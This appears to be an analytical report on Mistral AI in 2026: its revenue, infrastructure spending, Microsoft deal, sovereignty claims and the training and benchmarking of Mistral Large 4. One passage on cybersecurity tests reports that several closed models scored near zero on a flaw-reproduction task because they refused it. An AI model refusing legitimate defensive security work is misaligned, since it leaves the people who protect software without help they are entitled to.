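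In CNBC's *Mistral to explore designing own chips* (2026), Mensch called designing Mistral's own chips an interesting idea and said that owning the chips "should come at some point". For now, he said, Mistral relied on Nvidia and was "testing a few things here and there". He gave no budget or date for any chip project.

Mensch gave the cost of producing tokens as the reason, not independence. A chip designed in Paris would still have to be made in a factory, and the most advanced chip factories are mostly in Asia. Samsung, one of the three lead investors in the September round, makes chips for other companies, but its stated plan is to use Mistral's AI in its own manufacturing.

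### Does "assured access" describe this fairly?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argues that customers don't have to choose between American and European technology. He told Dastin that the July deal combined the two in a way that provides "continuous and assured access". In the joint announcement that AAP carried, Mensch said Mistral wanted to keep organizations "in control of their technology".

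The argument is strong for a ministry that uses Microsoft's software to run an open model on servers with no outside connection, because nobody can cut it off remotely. It's weaker for Microsoft's public cloud, because Microsoft has to obey American orders, even ones it disagrees with. Anthropic, for example, publicly disagreed with the June order but complied the same day. Smith can promise only that Microsoft will try to keep a service running, because Microsoft doesn't control what the US government does.

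Critics answer that the most important supplier, the chipmaker, is still American. La Clé Publique agrees but doesn't think this defeats the project. It argues that technological sovereignty means keeping enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice, and that buying American chips is very different from also renting almost all one's computing from American companies. This seems right, because a company that owns GPUs has years to find another supplier, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning.

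The protection also depends on how the customer gets the model:

| Route to a Mistral model | Who runs it | Reach of US law over the operator | What a US order could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | The customer | Depends on the customer's own US business | New chips |
| Outscale's qualified cloud | Outscale | Depends on Outscale's US business | New chips |
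| Mistral's European endpoint | Mistral | Possible, depending on the case | New chips and the work of American suppliers |
| Microsoft's public cloud | Microsoft or a partner | Clear | The service itself |

Microsoft's customers will get access to Mistral's French data centers. Dastin describes this as an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure for regulated industries. But if Microsoft runs the service and can open a customer's data, a US court can order Microsoft to hand it over, even if Mistral owns the GPUs.

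## How far had Mistral moved from model developer to cloud provider?

By late 2026 Mistral was planning to spend like a cloud company, but most of its income still seems to have come from models, software and services. It was also still training large models and previewed its biggest one in October.

### What would count as a shift

Mensch, the chief executive, would probably reject the distinction between model developer and cloud provider. At the Assemblée nationale hearing in May, he said that cloud and AI were the same thing, because AI accounts for the growth in cloud services and the rest is mostly a commodity. He has a point, since Mistral sells both a model and computing capacity when it sells tokens from its own model running on its own GPUs. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell tokens, and few people would call them cloud providers for that reason.

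Other sales are easier to classify. If a company rents a GPU cluster from Mistral to train its own model, or pays Mistral for tokens generated by the Chinese model GLM, it is paying for Mistral's machines and the work of running them. It could buy the same service from a company that had never trained a model. If such sales made up a large share of Mistral's income, that would mean Mistral had changed its business.

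Revenue alone could be misleading, because a company must build data centers before earning anything from them. The table shows what to expect from each kind of company.

| Measure | Model developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Licences, services and tokens from its own models | Rent for machines, and tokens from anyone's models |
| Spending | Mostly research, often on rented GPUs | Mostly processors and data centers |
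| Staff | Researchers, and engineers who build applications | People who build, run and sell capacity |
| Customers | Choose the model first | Choose the machines first |
| New models | Tries to keep up with the leaders | Can leave this to others |

### Revenue

Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in 2025, according to Nolan, and Techzine gave the same figure in February 2026. Mistral Compute's first outside customers arrived in March, so that $400 million can't have included rent for GPU clusters. It came from licences, services and tokens. Mistral must have produced most of those tokens on other companies' machines, because its own GPUs only entered production in February.

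Mistral then aimed to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR) by the end of 2026. ARR projects the current rate of recurring revenue over a full year, so reaching the target would not necessarily mean that Mistral had taken in $1 billion during 2026.

Mensch was probably talking about annualised revenue (ARR) when he told the hearing that Mistral was aiming for "1 billion in revenue". If ARR rose steadily from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, Mistral would take in about $650 million to $700 million over the year. €1 billion is about $1.16 billion, roughly 70% more than that.

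None of these totals separates sales of computing capacity from other revenue, but Mensch's example gives a rough limit. In it, a gigawatt brings in $20 billion a year, so the 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel would bring in $880 million a year if Mistral sold all of it. Selling half to outside customers would bring in $440 million, or 44% of the ARR target.

The real share was probably well below that. Mistral used the same site to train its own models and to run them for customers, and some of the GPUs may not have been in operation by September. The agreement with Microsoft should also have added little in 2026, since it depends on Vera Rubin GPUs that Mistral still had to install. It would add more if Mistral counts signed contracts in its ARR before the service starts, as some companies do.

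This could change quickly, because a five-year, $2 billion contract with Microsoft would alone bring in as much revenue each year as the whole company was earning at the start of 2026.

Accounts also differ on where Mistral's sales come from. Mensch said under oath in May that 75% came from Europe, while Nolan reported in August that about 40% came from the United States and other places outside Europe. Both figures can't be right for the same period. The mix may have changed, or one of them may have counted signed contracts and the other actual sales. Mistral's own sites are all in Europe, where an American company has less reason than a European one to rent GPUs. A higher share of sales outside Europe therefore makes it less likely that GPU rental is a large part of Mistral's revenue.

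### Spending

Mistral's plans changed much more than its revenue did. RTÉ describes the Les Ulis data center as part of a €4 billion investment strategy. If Mistral spends that money over 2026 and 2027, it will invest about €2 billion a year in infrastructure, roughly twice the 1 billion it was spending on research and development in 2026. (Mensch didn't specify the currency.)

By August, Mistral had spent only hundreds of millions on physical infrastructure, so its move from model developer to cloud provider was still mostly a plan. Its spending on models and infrastructure also overlaps, because Mistral trains its models on the GPUs it buys.

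Mistral's research budget is good evidence that it was still a model developer. Whether the budget was 1 billion euros or 1 billion dollars, it was larger than the $650 million to $700 million that Mistral was likely to take in during the year. A company that only wanted to rent out GPUs would have no reason to spend that much on research.

Mistral also pushed back its largest target. In May Mensch said the company wanted a gigawatt by 2029 and might reach it in 2028 or 2029. In August the target date was 2030. Mistral may have been allowing for delays, or it may have found that the work would take longer.

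Mensch also mentioned an 80 MW project in France for 2027 but didn't name the site. It would cover about two-thirds of the gap between the capacity of the sites Mistral had announced and its target of 200 MW by the end of that year.

Mistral still does only part of what the largest cloud companies do, because it leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners. Mensch called Mistral's stake in Campus AI, the planned 1.4 GW campus, very small and its role there "very minor". He said part of the campus would supply Mistral and another part the hyperscalers.

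### Staff

Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May. The best available clue to what kind of staff it still needed is a count of its job adverts by Zeki Data, a London company that tracks hiring. According to Nolan, Zeki Data found that a third of Mistral's 168 open positions, or about 56, were in selling to large companies and helping them get started. Zeki Data took this as a sign that Mistral wanted more technical staff working inside its customers' systems.

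Mistral looks more like a software and services company than a data center operator. Its acquisitions added staff for both computing infrastructure and model development. All 13 people who came from Koyeb went to work on Mistral Compute, while Emmi AI brought more than 30 researchers and engineers for industrial models.

Headcount probably understates the shift, however. Mistral can rent thousands of GPUs to Microsoft without hiring many people, whereas each new project inside a bank needs a team. If the cloud business grows as planned, it could bring in half of Mistral's revenue with a small fraction of its staff. Job adverts also exclude the builders and electricians who work for Mistral's landlords.

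### What customers bought

Most customers still ran Mistral's models in their own data centers or cloud accounts in August 2026, so they were buying software and help using it. Marjorie Janiewicz, the chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers had "very large strategic" multiyear deals that combine Mistral's models with long projects to change how the customer works. Mensch said many companies sign up for five or seven years.

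A long contract with Mistral is therefore not necessarily a contract for capacity. Out of more than 125 customers, only Microsoft and the five buyers of European Compute Units are known to have bought capacity years ahead. Their contracts may be much larger than average, but the typical customer was not yet coming to Mistral to rent machines.

Mistral had nevertheless started to charge for some ordinary cloud services. Mensch told the hearing that customers who host their software with Mistral pay by the token for AI, and for processor time and storage for other work. Processor time and storage are the low-margin services he wanted to add once the AI business was large enough. He didn't say how much of either Mistral sold.

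The company's website changed faster than its sales. On 9 September, the product menu on Mistral AI's funding announcement listed "AI Cloud" last of five items, after Studio, Forge and two versions of Vibe. In the autumn Mistral made "Cloud" one of five main headings, with inference and compute under it. "Research" was the first heading. A menu is easy to change, so this is better evidence of what Mistral wanted to sell than of what people were buying.

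In Mistral's August announcement, the head of Caisse des Dépôts called Mistral Compute a "European neocloud". The French Tech Journal used almost the same words in a broader sense. It argued that most work done by AI agents doesn't justify paying for the most expensive model at every step, so companies will use several models and need a platform to choose, run and control them. On this view, Mistral could provide that platform, with GPUs as only one part of the product, even if its own models were not the best.

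### Did work on large models continue?

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, four weeks after the funding round. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral describes it as its largest and most capable model.

Mistral said it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own data centers in Europe and ran the preview on the same infrastructure. This fits what Mensch told the hearing in May, that Mistral was training its next generation of models in France on the country's largest computing cluster.

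The number of GPUs is slightly uncertain. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) says that each of the 3,800 chips combines two GPUs with a general-purpose processor, which would make 7,600 GPUs. Mistral itself calls the chips "GPUs", so 3,800 is more likely.

The training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Deutscher describes how it works:

1. The model gets a task, such as correcting a program, and tries to complete it without human help. Each attempt is called a rollout.
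2. During the attempt it can run code in an isolated space or search the web.
3. Tests check the result, and another AI model analyzes it.
4. Mistral uses the analysis to adjust the model, which then tries more tasks.

Mistral ran tens of thousands of rollouts at once, producing 33 billion tokens a day, and used just under half of these tokens to improve the model. It would be unlikely to build a system like this if it were winding down its research.

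Deutscher found the open-weight Large 4 well behind leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding tests, but ahead of several open competitors, including Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran three of the coding tests privately before Mistral published them. Large 4 scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, about level with GLM-5.3 (61.0) and below Kimi K3 (68.0) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (74.2), although the versions of the test may differ. In its announcement, Mistral calls the model competitive with the strongest open-weight models in the world, which holds on this test against GLM-5.3 but less well against Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

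Mistral also ran a blind comparison with the data company Surge AI. Professional reviewers rated code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it:

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

Large 4's lead over the Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between it and Anthropic's models. The study is also Mistral's own, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

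Cybersecurity was Large 4's strongest subject. Mistral reports that the model ranked among the top five on Artificial Analysis's index of security tests. In one of these tests, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, higher than any other model, but several leading closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored close to zero because they refused to do the task. The result shows that Large 4 is useful to people who defend software and need a model that will do this work, but not that it is more capable than the models that refused.

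Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA, pas seulement dans les discours* (2026). Before that, security specialists and state authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral also said that Large 4 would be the basis for a new generation of specialized models. Three days after the preview, Mensch claimed that Mistral would catch up with the American leaders within months (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)).

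That is a very ambitious forecast, given that Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, performed on some tests at about the level OpenAI had reached a year and a half earlier, as Nolan noted. Still, it suggests that Mistral had not settled for hosting other people's models. Lacroix, the technology chief, was more modest, telling Nolan that everyone dreams of building the best models but that Mistral takes a "breadth-first" approach, with smaller models for things like speech and scanned documents alongside the big ones.

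### How renting competes with training

Mistral's GPUs can train its models, run them for customers or be rented out, but each GPU can do only one of these at a time. According to cafetech's *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral*, the sites near Paris and in Sweden are meant for all three uses. The Swedish site would increase Mistral's capacity by about half, which would ease the competition for GPUs but not end it.

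When Mistral uses GPUs for training, it gives up the rent it could have charged for them. Each GPU in Sweden has to bring in roughly €4 an hour to meet Mistral's forecast. At that rate, 3,800 GPUs would bring in about €11 million a month. Mistral didn't disclose how long it took to train Large 4. If training took three months, Mistral gave up around €33 million, which is small compared with an annual research budget of 1 billion.

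Long contracts could be a bigger problem than the lost rent. If Mistral has 22,000 GPUs, about what 44 MW can power, and rents out 70% of them for five years, it has 6,600 left. It could use those to train another model the size of Large 4, with 2,800 to spare for experiments and for customers who pay by the token. But if the next model needs three times as many GPUs as Large 4, or 11,400, the remaining GPUs won't be enough. Mistral would have to wait for a new site, rent machines from someone else, or pay a customer to give some back.

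Large training jobs make this harder because, as Mensch told the hearing, their GPUs must be close together. So 4,000 free GPUs spread across three data centers may be fine for answering customers' requests but of little use for training a large model.

Mistral can avoid some of the conflict. A rollout is a form of inference, and Mistral designed its system so that delayed rollouts don't slow the rest of the training. In principle it could run more rollouts at night, on GPUs that business customers use only during the day. It could also train on the newest machines and rent out the older ones. Neither approach works with a customer like Microsoft if the contract reserves particular GPUs around the clock.

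Mensch says that training comes first. This is easy to promise while most of the capacity is uncommitted, but once Mistral has sold capacity to Microsoft and the five European buyers, and has borrowed against those contracts, it can give training priority only on the remaining capacity.

### The case against the move, and Mistral's reply

FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that Mistral has changed its line of business. An AI laboratory hires researchers, collects data and buys computing time. An infrastructure company also has to find land, secure electricity, install thousands of GPUs, keep them available and replace them before they get too old. By trying to control more of these stages, Mistral gains a larger market, but it also faces higher costs and more competitors, and depends on more companies.

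FW.MEDIA is right about the extra work but overstates Mistral's share of it, since landlords such as Eclairion provide the land and electricity. Its objection is stronger on competition. Mistral had to keep up with a handful of laboratories as a developer, and as a cloud provider it also competes with companies that can buy more GPUs and borrow more cheaply. Some of them, such as Microsoft, sell Mistral's models.

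Mistral had already fallen behind by 2025, before any of its own GPUs were in production. Its first reasoning model came out only in June of that year and trailed one from DeepSeek. This timing doesn't strongly support the objection critics might raise, that building infrastructure distracts a small company from research. Nolan suggests that a lack of money may explain part of the gap. That would also have left Mistral short of computing power.

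Mistral's executives reply that owning capacity serves research. Lacroix told Nolan that the company had not wanted to get all its computing from one provider. Mensch argues that the margin from selling computing pays for research.

The argument about supply is convincing, because Mistral trained Large 4 on its own machines. The financial argument was still unproven in 2026. At the 50% gross margin in Mensch's example, each megawatt Mistral sells brings in about $10 million a year in gross profit. To fund a $1 billion research budget, it would have to sell 100 MW, more than twice what it had at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and use none of that for training. Until then, shareholders are paying for much of the research.

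The calculation looks better at 200 MW, where Mistral could sell half the capacity, keep the other half and use the margin on its sales to cover a research budget of today's size. But it would probably want a larger budget by then, and would also have to pay interest and salaries out of that margin.

FrenchWeb makes the more practical argument that people who sell computing to AI developers are more credible if they face the same problems in their own research. A customer whose training job keeps failing at 2,000 GPUs would presumably rather talk to someone who has just trained a model on 3,800. FrenchWeb also warns that Mistral has to make the two businesses work together without taking on all the constraints of each.

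### Compared with a neocloud, and with OVHcloud

CoreWeave, one of Mistral's suppliers, is close to being a pure neocloud. It has no large research laboratory that needs the same machines, so it can offer nearly all of them to customers.

If AI developers such as Black Forest Labs and Kyutai rent from Mistral during a shortage, they depend on a company that also wants GPUs for its own models, which may compete with theirs. They could reasonably ask for a contract that stops Mistral from taking the machines back.

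Mistral can also use GPUs it can't rent out to train its own models. When a company that only rents out machines loses a customer, its GPUs sit idle until it finds another. Training a model won't repay a loan straight away, but it makes the unrented GPUs less of a waste.

SemiAnalysis wrote that Mistral had "pivoted or added" a neocloud business once it had bought its GPUs. "Added" describes 2026 better, because Mistral kept its older business and most of its customers still used that business.

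OVHcloud, a much older French cloud provider, was moving in the opposite direction. On 17 November 2026 it launched its first AI model, Olala, to show that it could design language models as well as host other companies' (Technomedia's *OVHcloud lance Olala et défie Mistral dans la bataille de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026)). The first version has 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Mistral's Large 4. Octave Klaba, who founded OVHcloud in 1999 and runs it, wants to make money from AI without spending billions on it.

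OVHcloud already had a large cloud business when it added a small model, Olala, and it could drop the model and keep nearly all its customers. Mistral started with models and later added a small cloud business. If it stopped training models, it would still have its GPUs and the contracts for them, but it would be a small neocloud with one large site, and many of its customers would have little reason to stay.
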